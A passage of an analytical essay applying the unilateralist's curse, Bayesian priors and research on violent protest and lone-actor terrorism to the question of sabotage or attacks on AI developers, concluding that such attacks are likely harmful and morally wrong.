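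This is awkward for anyone who wants the calculation to forbid lone acts, because it leaves a careful person among careful people with no reason to refrain. But that holds only if the other 14 are all careful. If all 15 act on the same reasoning, they are naive agents again and the chance of a wrong act is 99%. Even one naive person among the other 14 changes the result, since that person's inaction is stronger evidence against the act than a careful person's. Anna should then put the chance that the act is good at about 26% if she is decisive, and she should refrain.

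If the others would refrain regardless of what they thought of the act, for example because they fear prison, Anna can learn nothing about its value from their inaction. But to rely on this, she would have to know why people she may never have met are holding back. Even then, she would have only her own judgment, which is wrong a quarter of the time in this example and may be wrong more often about an attack.

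### Whether people make the correction

Experiments with mock juries provide some evidence that people can reason about being decisive. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) compared majority and unanimity rules in groups of three or six people making a jury-like decision, with and without deliberation before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as game theory predicts.

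The theory predicts much of this. If private signals are 75% accurate and both kinds of error are equally bad, jurors who can't deliberate should vote to convict despite a signal of innocence about 30% of the time in a jury of three and 64% of the time in a jury of six. The theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts. That makes the experiment less reassuring, because the group's outcome is what matters in a unilateralist situation, and a few people who don't make the correction can undo the restraint of everyone who does.

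In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) used a voting experiment to test whether people draw the right inferences from the case in which their vote is decisive. Between 50% and 80% of participants behaved suboptimally, depending on the feedback they received. Their main difficulty was learning from an event that was only hypothetical. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), Esponda and Vespa reported that the mistake persisted both with experience and with hints about being decisive.

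The other people who could carry out an attack don't announce their refusals, so someone considering a lone attack has to imagine those refusals and take them as seriously as real ones. This is harder than learning from refusals that were announced one by one. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) reports that, outside voting too, people departed further from the correct use of evidence when they had to reason about information they hadn't yet seen.

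The two sets of results are compatible because the difficulty depends on the problem. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, gave people several variations on the jury game, and a large portion behaved as if they understood what being decisive implied, but they largely failed in one further variation. Ward suggests that this may be because they had to draw conclusions from other players' counterintuitive strategies. Anna faces much the same task in the randomising equilibrium, since she has to work out what it means when people who favour an act mostly refrain from it.

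The experiments by Lewis and colleagues come closest to the unilateralist's curse itself, and there too people held back somewhat but usually not enough.

Firms with money at stake seem to do better. The United States government auctions the right to drill for oil and gas in tracts of the seabed. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studies auctions from 1954 to 1970 for tracts in areas where nobody had yet drilled. Firms couldn't drill exploratory wells before bidding, so they relied on seismic surveys. Typically six firms shared the cost of a $12 million survey of a large area, and they often interpreted the same data very differently. Each firm or group of firms then submitted a sealed bid, and the highest bidder usually won the tract at the price it had offered.

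This is a good test because Hendricks and colleagues could compare the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. They found that firms were aware of the winner's curse. Firms bid less than they expected a tract to be worth, and they bid less aggressively on tracts with more than six potential bidders, where winning was a stronger sign that they had overestimated the value. A model in which firms ignored what winning implied about a tract's value did not fit the data. But on tracts with six or fewer potential bidders, firms tended to overbid because they had overestimated the tracts' value.

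*Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, a later analysis of offshore lease auctions, also found evidence that bidders were partly estimating a value common to all of them, which is the condition for a winner's curse.

Oil companies had advantages that a lone saboteur lacks. They bid on many tracts, employed specialists to interpret the surveys, and learned what was under the seabed when they drilled. A firm that kept overpaying would see the losses in its accounts. Someone who attacks an AI developer may make only one such decision, and may never learn whether it did good. So the oil companies' success is weak evidence that such a person would make the correction unprompted.

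### When institutions make the correction instead

People may not need to reason this well if their institutions limit the damage. In his 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong accepted their argument and asked where it matters in practice. He thought a single city was unlikely to start cooling the planet despite the rest of the world's objections, because countries are used to settling such matters through long, tedious negotiation. Negotiators share information and compare their estimates of the benefits, which reduces the curse even if none of them has heard of it.

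In some settings, society benefits when people ignore the curse. Armstrong describes a researcher who uses computer screening to find a promising malaria drug that shows signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to find such dangers. Most entrepreneurs who back an idea that everyone else thinks worthless will fail, but an economy gains from having people who try. In both cases, other people can stop a mistake or limit the harm.

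Armstrong names three areas where these protections are weak. The first is extreme risks, such as the escape of a flu virus that scientists have made more dangerous, because ordinary safety reviews developed around ordinary problems. The second is fields with too little regulation. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch the harm from leaded petrol, so its designer should have taken much more care. The third is new technologies, for which rules seldom exist in advance. He thought that future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, belonged to all three, so people making decisions about it would need to allow for the curse themselves.

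## The argument applied to sabotage of AI developers

Armstrong had researchers and inventors in mind, and Bostrom and colleagues wrote mostly about scientists, governments and journalists. Nobody seems to have published a full version of the argument about attacks on AI developers. The version here is a reconstruction, which combines the model with points that people who worry about AI have made informally:

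1. Many people could each attack an AI developer without anyone else's agreement.
2. Each of them judges the attack's effect on the common good with a large error, and these errors are at least partly independent.
3. One attack is enough to cause most of the harm.
4. Much of that harm is hard to undo.
5. So if someone privately concludes that an attack would do good, this is only weak evidence that it would.
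6. There are grounds for expecting an attack to do more harm than good that don't depend on that person's own estimate.
7. So the person should still expect the attack to do harm, and should not carry it out.

The unilateralist's curse supports the argument only through step 5. Step 6 needs a separate justification, and the conclusion doesn't follow without step 6.

### How well the premises hold

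Nobody knows how many people are worried enough about AI to consider such an attack, able to carry it out, and trying to do good. The group may be small, but the argument doesn't require a large one. If an act is worth −1, five naive agents are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one of them will do it.

Sabotage by states is a different case because only a few governments could do it, and they can threaten and negotiate before they act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. One government could still misjudge the situation and attack when the others would not, but with so few potential saboteurs, this risk is much smaller than with private individuals.

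The argument depends most on the premise that agents make large errors. If 1,000 naive agents could each carry out an act worth −2, somebody is almost certain to do it. With only 100 agents, the chance is still 90%. But if all 1,000 judged twice as accurately, the chance would fall to 3.1%. Large errors also weaken a favourable judgment when only one person could act, because an estimate's reliability doesn't depend on how many people could act on it.

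Anyone estimating the value of an attack is likely to make large errors. They have to guess whether the damage will delay anyone, whether competitors will catch up in the meantime, how the public and several governments will react, and whether anybody will use the delay to make AI safer. A mistake about any one of these can make a harmful attack seem beneficial.

High stakes don't make up for the uncertainty. If AI threatens everyone's life, even a small chance of preventing that seems very valuable, and a small chance of making it more likely is just as bad. In the model, multiplying both V* and the typical error by a million leaves p unchanged, because p depends only on the size of the harm relative to the error. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum post, makes the related point that things can always get worse. For example, raising the chance of extinction from 98% to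 99% halves the chance of survival.

It's less clear that one attack causes most of the harm. The same post predicts that a single act of violence would probably brand everyone who worries about AI as an extremist. A reader objected that radical environmental groups have carried out attacks without much effect on mainstream climate activism, but neither the post nor the reader offered measurements. Some of the harm grows with the number of attacks, since each one can injure more people.

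Yudkowsky (2026), who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban must apply everywhere to achieve anything, because a system built in another country would be just as deadly. If he's right, a lone saboteur can do much of the damage of a whole campaign of sabotage but obtain almost none of the benefit.

Step 5 would hold even if the harm were easy to undo, but irreversibility makes it worse to act on a weak judgment. Extinction can't be undone either, so someone who expects it soon may argue that waiting is the irreversible choice. That is a reason to attack only if the attack would make extinction less likely, which the person is in a poor position to judge.

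### Informal versions

Contributors to online forums have made nearly the same argument without the mathematics. One defended the taboo against violence and added that people who claim to be exceptions to it are "nearly always wrong" and almost always do more harm than good.

The curse partly explains why this might be true, because the people who act are the ones who judged their own case most favourably. But the contributor gave no evidence for "nearly always". Nor does it follow from the model, because how often attackers are wrong depends on how many of the possible attacks would do good.

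Suppose that 90% of possible attacks are worth −1 and the other 10% are worth +1. If one naive person decides about each of them, 63% of the attacks that take place are harmful. If five people could each act, the figure is 84%. With a thousand people it is 90%, the same as the share among all possible attacks, because somebody carries out every one, good or bad. At that point, an observer can't infer anything about whether an attack was a good idea from the fact that somebody was convinced enough to carry it out.

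If half of the possible attacks were worth +1 instead, only 37% of the attacks carried out by five people would be harmful. Adding people would still lead to more mistakes, but attackers would usually be right. The forum claim therefore depends on beneficial attacks being rare among the possible ones.

Another contributor accepted that if humanity would certainly go extinct unless someone committed a violent act, that would be a strong consideration in favour of the act. But they argued that real situations are almost never so clear, that a person who thinks theirs is clear is probably mistaken, and that the side effects will follow however justified the person felt. This argument is close to the reasoning behind step 5, though it doesn't mention the other people who could act and chose not to.

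Yudkowsky argues that an attack would fail to prevent extinction no matter who tried it, so his objection doesn't depend on how many people might misjudge one. He compares the would-be attacker to a parent who asks how sure they must be that their child has cancer before they start killing puppies. No degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A reader complained that the comparison is too easy, since an attacker at least picks someone who is helping to cause the problem. Even so, the comparison distinguishes how bad the danger is from whether a particular act would reduce it, two questions that people tend to confuse.

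### The starting estimate

The curse lowers the confidence anyone should place in a favourable estimate of sabotage's effects, but it doesn't show that sabotage is harmful. If an attack on a developer would save lives, it would do so however many people could carry it out.

For that, a person needs a starting estimate, which statisticians call a prior: what they should expect an attack of this kind to be worth before considering their own impression of the particular case. Suppose that the prior has a mean of −1, that the true values of such attacks vary around it with a variance of 1, and that the person's own estimate has an error with the same variance. The person studies one attack and estimates its value at +1. Since the prior and the estimate are equally reliable, they deserve equal weight, and the attack's expected value is

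(−1 + 1)/2 = 0.

So a clearly favourable judgment has brought the person only to the point of indifference, and we haven't yet allowed for anyone else.

When the variances differ, the expected value is m + w(x − m), where m is the mean of the prior, x is the person's estimate, and w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. A less reliable estimate has a smaller w, so the expected value is closer to the prior mean. The table shows the expected value of an attack that a person estimates at +1, if the true values have a standard deviation of 1.

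| Mean of the prior | Typical error of 1 | Typical error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| −2 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

These figures apply when only one person can act. If others could have carried out the same attack, a careful person also assumes that they judged it harmful and held back. The expected value in the worked example then falls below zero. How far it falls depends on how many others there are and how much their errors overlap, but the person would now need an estimate above +1 to break even.

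Someone whose prior was +1 could accept all of this and still expect the attack to do good, because allowing for other people would lower their expectation but not necessarily make it negative. The argument therefore has little force against a person who already believes that sabotage usually works, unless there is evidence against that belief. But the belief is still open to question, because it is also an estimate, and people with unusually high estimates of sabotage in general are more likely to consider it.

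The usual grounds for a negative prior concern other developers, public opinion and security.

Yudkowsky argues that if the head of one AI company tried to shut it down, the owners would replace him. If a government ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips it could no longer use. If one researcher died before making a discovery, somebody else would make a similar one a few months later. He also denies that partial success would bring a partial benefit. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, wouldn't save 5% of the people whom superhuman AI would otherwise kill, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

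This shows that the benefit is probably small, but not that an attack does harm. The benefit also depends on what a delay is worth. In one forum exchange, a sceptic pointed out that sabotage could be useful without stopping AI development, because if an international agreement is possible but takes time, slowing the research gives diplomats longer to reach one. Another contributor replied that a very successful cyberattack might gain a week while setting diplomacy back by years. Both figures are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, the person who most wants a delay has the strongest reason not to attack.

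The sceptic also argued that someone who is certain of extinction should try anything with a chance of success. But someone who is literally certain of extinction believes that nothing has a chance of success. If they think there is a 1% chance of survival, they need to ask where it comes from. If they think it comes mostly from governments agreeing to stop, or from companies taking the danger more seriously, then doing something that made either less likely would reduce that chance.

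Public backlash can reach people who had nothing to do with an attack. PauseAI and Stop AI had both disowned the April firebombing, but Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) still described them as facing questions about it. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, went further and suggested that describing AI in apocalyptic terms may now itself be dangerous. It accepted that there are legitimate questions about AI safety, but treated an attack as a reason to object to how people raise them.

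A reported threat has already led one AI developer to tighten its security. In November 2025, callers warned the police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to kill OpenAI employees, and the company locked down its San Francisco offices, according to RealClearMarkets. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that actual violence would have much more lasting effects. Companies would keep more of their research secret, cancel outside audits and treat employees who raise concerns as possible security threats. Frightened executives might also hurry to deploy their systems. These are plausible guesses, but nobody has tested them.

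That post lists eighteen reasons to expect violence to backfire, but many of them follow from the same two predictions, that the public will blame the movement and that governments will crack down, so they shouldn't count as eighteen separate pieces of evidence. The post's author also admitted to leaving out the strongest case for violence, for fear that someone would quote it out of context. More generally, a commenter had noticed that people who support terrorism are unlikely to turn up and point out the mistakes. Forums have good reasons to discourage them, but their absence makes agreement on a forum about the harm of violence weaker evidence than it looks. For a better starting estimate, we need research that doesn't depend on who is willing to speak.

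### Evidence on violent protest

*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) statistically combines earlier studies, in a meta-analysis, to find out how a movement's use of violence affects outsiders' support for it. In a typical experiment, participants read about a real or invented movement that uses violent or nonviolent tactics, then say how much they support it.

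Orazani and colleagues defined violence as intentionally inflicting physical harm on an opponent. They counted petitions, roadblocks and the peaceful occupation of government buildings as nonviolent. Earlier studies had found effects of very different sizes. Most had compared violent tactics directly with nonviolent ones without a control group, so a difference could mean that violence loses support or that nonviolence gains it.

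A reader who had reviewed this research reported the results in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Nonviolent tactics raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a modest effect that would move an average person's support above that of about 60% of a control group. Violent tactics lowered support by 0.04 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.19 to +0.12, so the experiments found no clear effect of violence in either direction.

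This is weaker evidence of backlash than many of the warnings suggest. On average, violent movements didn't clearly lose support, but they didn't gain it as nonviolent ones did. An attack also causes injuries, damage and arrests, so if it doesn't increase support, its value is negative unless it does good in some other way. The result therefore still supports a prior below zero, though it doesn't show how far below.

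The experiments also differ from a lone attack on an AI company. Participants judged tactics that a movement had adopted, whereas the organised groups in the AI case disowned the attack. Participants also reported their attitudes after reading a description, which may not predict how they would vote or what a government would do. Orazani and colleagues hypothesised, rather than found, that people would be less accepting of violence against a private organisation than against a state, and less accepting of violence in their own country than abroad. If so, the averages would overstate how favourably Americans would view an attack on an American company.

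Another commenter on the essay thought the method was biased against violence. Such experiments can't measure how a violent group may intimidate people into not criticising it, and researchers may be reluctant to publish a paper showing that violence works. The objection about intimidation is stronger for an armed organisation than for one person whom the police arrest within hours.

In *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, Orazani, Wohl and Leidner report three experiments about invented movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom, each with roughly 450 participants. People were more willing to support violence if they read that the movement had turned to it after nonviolence had failed. An attacker might claim that lawful efforts to control AI had failed, but the public would have to agree, and willingness to support violence isn't evidence that violence achieves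 anything.

Violence might also help the moderates in a movement by making them look reasonable, as McAdam suggested after the April attacks. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate, they found that the presence of a radical faction increased support for a moderate one. This is evidence against the claim that extremists always damage their own side, and anyone setting a prior should take it into account. But it is too narrow to justify an attack, because more support for a moderate group may not change policy, and the attack may do harm in other ways.

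Studies of disruptive climate protest, which often involves blocking roads or similar tactics, also have mixed results. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* reports that some found less support for the activists or their policies, others found no loss of support, and a few found more concern about the climate or more media coverage of it. Studies with conflicting results often used different methods.

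*Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* cites historical research by Wasow that links violent protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 to hostile media coverage and a shift of white voters towards the Republicans large enough to tip an election. The Black Lives Matter protesters interviewed for the paper knew that riots could damage the movement's reputation, but thought riots were necessary because the media might otherwise pay no attention. Many others who shared their aim had weighed the same risk and reached a different conclusion, as we would expect from the premise about large errors.

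The best-known figures come from Chenoweth and Stephan, who compared violent and nonviolent campaigns in the twentieth century. According to Orazani and colleagues, Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns facing a government crackdown were six times more likely to reach their stated goals than violent ones. These were large campaigns, typically to overthrow a government or win independence, so it isn't obvious how the result applies to a dispute over one technology. The period may also matter. Using data from 1789 to 2019, *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* finds a link between nonviolent movements and later democratisation in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, but no clear link before 1900.

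None of this research measured the effect of one person attacking a company. It supports a negative prior mainly because it gives no evidence of a dependable benefit to weigh against the obvious harms. The −1 in the worked example is illustrative. A reasonable person could choose a number closer to zero, but a number well above zero would be harder to defend.

### The moral case that does not depend on outcomes

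Many people think violence against people is wrong whatever it achieves. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that after the attack, PauseAI said everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". They would deserve to be safe even if the attack had delayed dangerous research by ten years.

This seems to be how most people think about violent protest. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum reports a 2019 survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. People supported a movement much more when its tactics were nonviolent rather than violent, mainly because they believed nonviolence was morally right and less because they thought it worked better.

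People who hold this view may object to estimating an attack's value at all. If the only thing wrong with a murder is that its expected value is −0.6, a revised estimate could make it right. The calculation also treats the victim's death as one harm among others, to be weighed against a delay or a change in public opinion, when the victim has a claim not to be killed that doesn't depend on the total. Making such estimates may also encourage a person who dislikes the result to try again with different numbers.

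A similar objection came up in response to Yudkowsky's essay, when some people asked whether he meant that terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI. According to one commenter, he replied that he had said no such thing and linked to the essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". The commenter noted that long explanations of why terrorism wouldn't work make some people uneasy when they expect a loud statement that it is evil. Others in the discussion had called it evil, but said that doing so was unlikely to persuade someone already considering it.

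A person can refuse to attack someone because it is wrong and also believe that the attack would backfire, just as a doctor can refuse to falsify a trial both because it is dishonest and because patients would get worse treatment. The argument from the curse is useful mainly for someone who has already set aside the objection that the attack is wrong.

Someone who believes that AI researchers are about to kill everyone may not think that attacking them means rejecting morality. Most moral views that forbid killing allow force in defence of others, and the person may claim that exception. But the exception normally requires that the force be necessary and have some prospect of stopping the threat. Whether an attack meets those conditions is a factual question, and the person's judgment of it is as unreliable as before, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

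The two reasons don't cover exactly the same acts. The moral case is strongest against violence that kills or injures people. Many would also condemn deliberate damage to property that put nobody in danger, but others think a serious enough cause can justify it. The case against that kind of sabotage depends more on what the act would do.

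## Where real people and real acts differ from the model

Many people who fear AI would never attack anyone, whatever they thought an attack might achieve. In the basic model, people refrain only because they estimate that an act would do no good. Real people also refrain because they think violence is wrong, obey the law, or don't want to go to prison. An outsider can't easily tell which reason applies.

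### What people's inaction reveals

Some people have never estimated the value of an attack, so their inaction is no evidence about whether one would work. *Taking political violence seriously*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that people with strong moral principles tend to feel no impulse to violence and so never treat it as a serious option.

Anna can therefore learn less from other people's refusals than the earlier calculation implied, but she can still learn something if a few of them would have acted on a favourable judgment. Suppose, as before, that everyone's impression of the act is right 75% of the time. Each of the others now has a 90% chance of being someone who would refrain regardless, and is otherwise naive. Any one of them refrains with probability

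0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925

if the act is good, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975 if it is bad. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the act is good by 0.925/0.975, or about 0.95. When everyone was naive, each refusal divided the odds by three.

| People who could act | Chance that each of the others would refrain regardless | Chance that the act is good, if Anna's impression is favourable and nobody else acts |
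|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 90% | 71% |
| 100 | 90% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.9% |

The result depends mainly on how many of the others would have acted if they had thought it a good idea. If there are about ten such people, their inaction is strong evidence against the act, even if they are hidden among 90 who would never have acted. If there is only about one, Anna has little evidence beyond her own impression. Nobody knows the number for attacks on AI developers, and any errors these people share would weaken the evidence further.

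People who would refrain regardless also can't act by mistake, so they shouldn't be counted in N. If 990 people out of a thousand would never attack anyone, the chance that somebody mistakenly carries out an act worth −3 falls from 74% to 1.3%. But for an act worth −1, the remaining ten still leave an 82% chance.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that a group may already have a bias against acting alone, and that asking its members to be more reluctant would then make the bias worse. Their example is scholars of past ages, who may have deferred too much to authority. Most societies have a strong taboo against political violence, so most people are probably reluctant enough already. But the taboo doesn't restrain those who reject it, and they are the ones who might attack.

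The people who could carry out an attack are also an unrepresentative group. Bostrom and colleagues note, when discussing who should get a vote, that some people lack the ability to carry out an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Someone who concluded years ago that sabotage would backfire is therefore not among the people who could commit it today. Their judgment still counts against sabotage, but a person who considers only the others who could act today will overlook that judgment.

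Refusals based on conscience or law may also be somewhat informative. Armstrong mentions an argument associated with the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that a society's traditions contain collective wisdom about how to restrain dangerous tendencies. If the taboo on political violence developed partly because such violence usually turned out badly, someone who obeys it without thinking is relying on other people's experience. But this is evidence about political violence in general, and a person who expects human extinction will say that the people who formed the tradition never faced anything like it.

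Fear of prison is a less convincing explanation for why people refrain from sabotage when they expect AI to kill everyone. Someone who believed that an attack would save their family might accept twenty years in prison. If they do nothing, they may not believe an attack would save them, although people often fail to make sacrifices they think are worthwhile.

### What people have said publicly

Many people who share the fear of AI, including Yudkowsky, have publicly said that attacks would do harm, so we don't have to infer their views from silence. *You can't trust violence*, whose author considers the risks from AI unacceptable, was written after the firebombing of Altman's home. It argues that terrorism would backfire, for much the same reasons as *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives.

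These statements are more direct evidence than silence, but people may have other reasons for making them. A campaign group has to condemn an attack to protect its reputation, and anyone who privately approved would be wise to keep quiet. Many condemnations also combine several objections. *Taking political violence seriously* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who condemned the attacks as immoral, illegal and ineffective. Someone already sure that violence is immoral has little need to examine whether it is effective, and might call it ineffective without having done so.

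Private actions are harder to dismiss as public relations than public statements are. *You can't trust violence* reports that its author phoned AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about a former leader of Stop AI, who had disappeared after indicating that he might use violence against OpenAI. Someone who secretly thought such violence would help would probably not have made those calls. The calls don't prove that the author had weighed the consequences, since conscience could also explain them. The reasons people give are more useful than the number of people who give them, because a reader can check a reason whatever the motive behind it.

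*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* notes that some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, have taunted people who fear extinction for not being violent. Yudkowsky argues that if these accelerationists expected violence to slow AI down, they would be afraid of provoking it, so their eagerness suggests that they expect it to help their own side. The argument is appealing because accelerationists have no stake in the safety movement's reputation. But some of them may only have been accusing their opponents of not believing their own warnings, in which case the taunts are not evidence of what they think violence would achieve.

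Agreement is much weaker outside the safety movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that some opponents of AI celebrated the attack. They may have predicted different consequences or cared about different things, such as punishing a rich executive.

### Disagreement about values

The model doesn't cover people who want different things. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that the agents "share a single utility function", which means that they would all rank outcomes in the same order. They don't say what the common good consists of. It might depend on how evenly wellbeing is distributed, or include things that are valuable in themselves. But everyone must have the same idea of it, or V* would differ from person to person.

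Suppose two people agree that an attack would kill one person and lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average. One counts lives and thinks the attack is worthwhile, while the other thinks nobody may kill an innocent person for such a small change in a distant risk. More evidence about the attack's effects won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about those effects.

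Averaging doesn't settle the matter either. Write a person's estimate of an act's value as

B − λH + e,

where B is the future benefit, H is the present harm, λ is the weight that this person gives to present harm, and e is their error about the facts. In a large group, the average of the errors approaches zero. The average of the weights approaches only whatever the members happen to think on average, and this depends on who belongs to the group.

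For example, let B be 4 and H be 1, and suppose nobody makes a factual error. Five people whose weights are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 6 value the act at +3, +1, −1, −1 and −2. The average is zero and the vote is three to two against acting. If another person with a weight of 1 joined, the average would become positive and the vote would be tied, though nobody would have learned anything about the act.

Averaging would help more if there were a correct weight that everyone was trying to estimate. Some philosophers believe there are moral truths of this kind, and many of them explain moral disagreements as disagreements about facts. That explanation doesn't fit the example, where everyone agrees on the facts. A person who gives little weight to present harm would need a further reason to think the others are closer to the truth.

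Other people's refusals are also weaker evidence when values differ. In *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a person favours acting when the probability that the act is good exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks wrongly acting is as bad as wrongly refraining has a threshold of 50%. If Anna thinks wrongly refraining is three times as bad as wrongly acting, her threshold is 25%. Someone with a 50% threshold who puts the probability at 40% will refrain, but Anna could accept that figure and still want to act.

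Differences in values make it more likely that somebody acts. If an act is worth −3 by the group's average values, and differences in values spread people's estimates as much as errors do, the chance that at least one of 100 naive people acts rises from 12.6% to about 82%. The person most willing to act then tends to overestimate the benefit and also care unusually little about the harm. Even if the facts turn out as this person expected, most of the others will still think the act was wrong.

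There is still a case for deference, but it is less about accuracy. Bostrom and colleagues compare deference with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which people should normally accept an authority's directives if this helps them act on the reasons that already apply to them. That has little force for someone who thinks the authority has the wrong values. Such a person has more reason to consider what would happen if everyone were allowed to attack whenever their own values favoured it. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer could hold campaigners for a pause responsible for millions of deaths, and would then be allowed to attack them. Both sides can therefore prefer a rule that restrains everybody, even if they never agree about AI.

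*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes a similar case for law. People can learn what the law forbids and avoid its penalties, even when they think it unjust, but they can't do this if any stranger might decide to use force against them. In a discussion called *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, Timothy Underwood argued that private violence, unlike filing a lawsuit, makes society see a person as having broken the terms of cooperation and marks them as "an enemy of ethical cooperators".

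One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that states can be unpredictable and violent too, and argued that the English Parliament's fight against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament upheld rules that the king was breaking. Another reader thought political violence useful only where people have no alternative such as democratic elections. So the case for deference is weaker where lawful opposition is impossible. That is hard to claim about AI policy in the United States, where people can campaign, sue and vote, although someone who expects extinction soon may say these methods are too slow.

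### Acts that add up

In the basic model, once one person has acted, a second person's act adds nothing. This may be roughly true of publishing a secret, but it is less true of sabotage, since two attacks usually cause more damage than one.

Suppose instead that each attack adds the same amount to the total. Anna's choice then matters whether or not anyone else acts, so she no longer has a reason to correct for being decisive by imagining that everyone else has refrained. She should still move her estimate towards her prior and take account of any opinions she knows others hold.

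The group's excess of mistaken acts also disappears when the effects of separate acts add up. If initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common, five naive people then add an average of 1.71 per initiative, five times as much as one person alone. In the original model, they add only 0.21. If they pooled their judgments, with all five acting whenever their average estimate was above zero and none acting otherwise, they would add 2.44.

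If each attack does a little harm, the total harm grows with the number of attackers. Among a thousand naive people considering acts worth −1 each, about 159 would act and reduce the common good by 159, whereas in the original model the loss could never exceed 1. But if each attack were worth +1, about 841 people would act, and the curse would provide no argument against them. The case against sabotage would then depend almost entirely on whether we have other grounds for expecting harm (step 6 of the argument in the previous section).

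Yudkowsky claims that slightly less AI research would save nobody. He contrasts AI with causes such as climate change, where stopping one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler a century later. If he is right, a series of small attacks is worse than a single one, because the injuries and arrests add up but the benefits don't.

Attacks may also achieve nothing until there are a great many of them. *Taking political violence seriously* criticises other writers for showing only that individual acts fail, and argues that a campaign large enough to matter is impractical. It would need thousands of people to cooperate in secret, and would have to succeed before companies improved their security. The post concludes that a worldwide ban on superhuman AI, often dismissed as unrealistic, would be easier to bring about, because its supporters can organise openly and work towards it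 through smaller laws.

The spoiler case supports this conclusion, because any member of a secret campaign who changes their mind can expose it. If each of a thousand members independently had only a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody did would be about 0.004%. A lone attacker therefore can't reasonably justify an act as a contribution to a larger campaign, because almost certainly no such campaign exists.

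### Who acts, and what they do

The value of an attack may also depend on who carries it out. An attack by a well-known safety campaigner would probably do the movement more damage than the same attack by a stranger. For example, it might be worth −3 if the campaigner does it and −1 if the stranger does. The campaigner's refusal is then weaker evidence that the stranger should also refuse, because it may reflect only the harm that the campaigner's own involvement would do.

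Yudkowsky doubts that an attacker can spare the movement by staying outside it, because society tends to penalise any faction that appears to benefit from violence, even if its leaders disown the attacker. He sees some sense in this, since leaders could otherwise send out assassins and then deny responsibility.

The history of environmentalism is some evidence that a few people can affect a whole movement's image. According to *You can't trust violence*, a small number of activists committed arson or drove spikes into trees, which can injure loggers, and this was enough to bring the word "ecoterrorist" into the language. The author thinks the attacks made environmentalists in general seem more radical than they were, but offers no data for this. The claim is compatible with the earlier objection that such attacks had little effect on mainstream climate activism, since a movement can get a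 worse image without losing its main political fights.

Attacks on property and attacks on people may have different effects, so even good evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. *You can't trust violence* nevertheless counts forceful attacks on property as violence, because many people do so too, such attacks can escalate when people defend their property, and arson is hard to commit without endangering somebody. An attacker who intends only to damage a building may therefore cause many of the effects of an attack on people.

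### Lone attackers

All of this concerns people who at least try to estimate an attack's effects. In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found no uniform profile. Many but not all were socially isolated, and their attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive. In about 82% of cases, other people knew of the attacker's grievance beforehand, and in about 64%, the attacker had told family or friends that they intended to act.

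*A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) compared the 119 lone attackers with 119 members of terrorist groups. About 32% of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, compared with about 3% of the group members. One possible explanation is that groups turn away recruits who seem unstable. About two thirds of the lone attackers had no known history of mental illness, so a lone attacker is not necessarily ill, but may not resemble the careful person in the model either.

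These studies concern terrorists with various causes, and there have been too few attacks on AI developers to tell whether the attackers are similar. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* says that leaders who ask their followers to be peaceful can't expect to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is.

Grievance could matter as much as illness. *You can't trust violence* offers the guess that movements usually turn violent because their members suffer violent oppression, not because of their ideas alone, though it notes exceptions such as the bombing of abortion clinics. Someone who wants revenge, or wants an executive to be afraid, may not care much whether an attack improves the common good, and the unilateralist's curse gives such a person no reason to stop.

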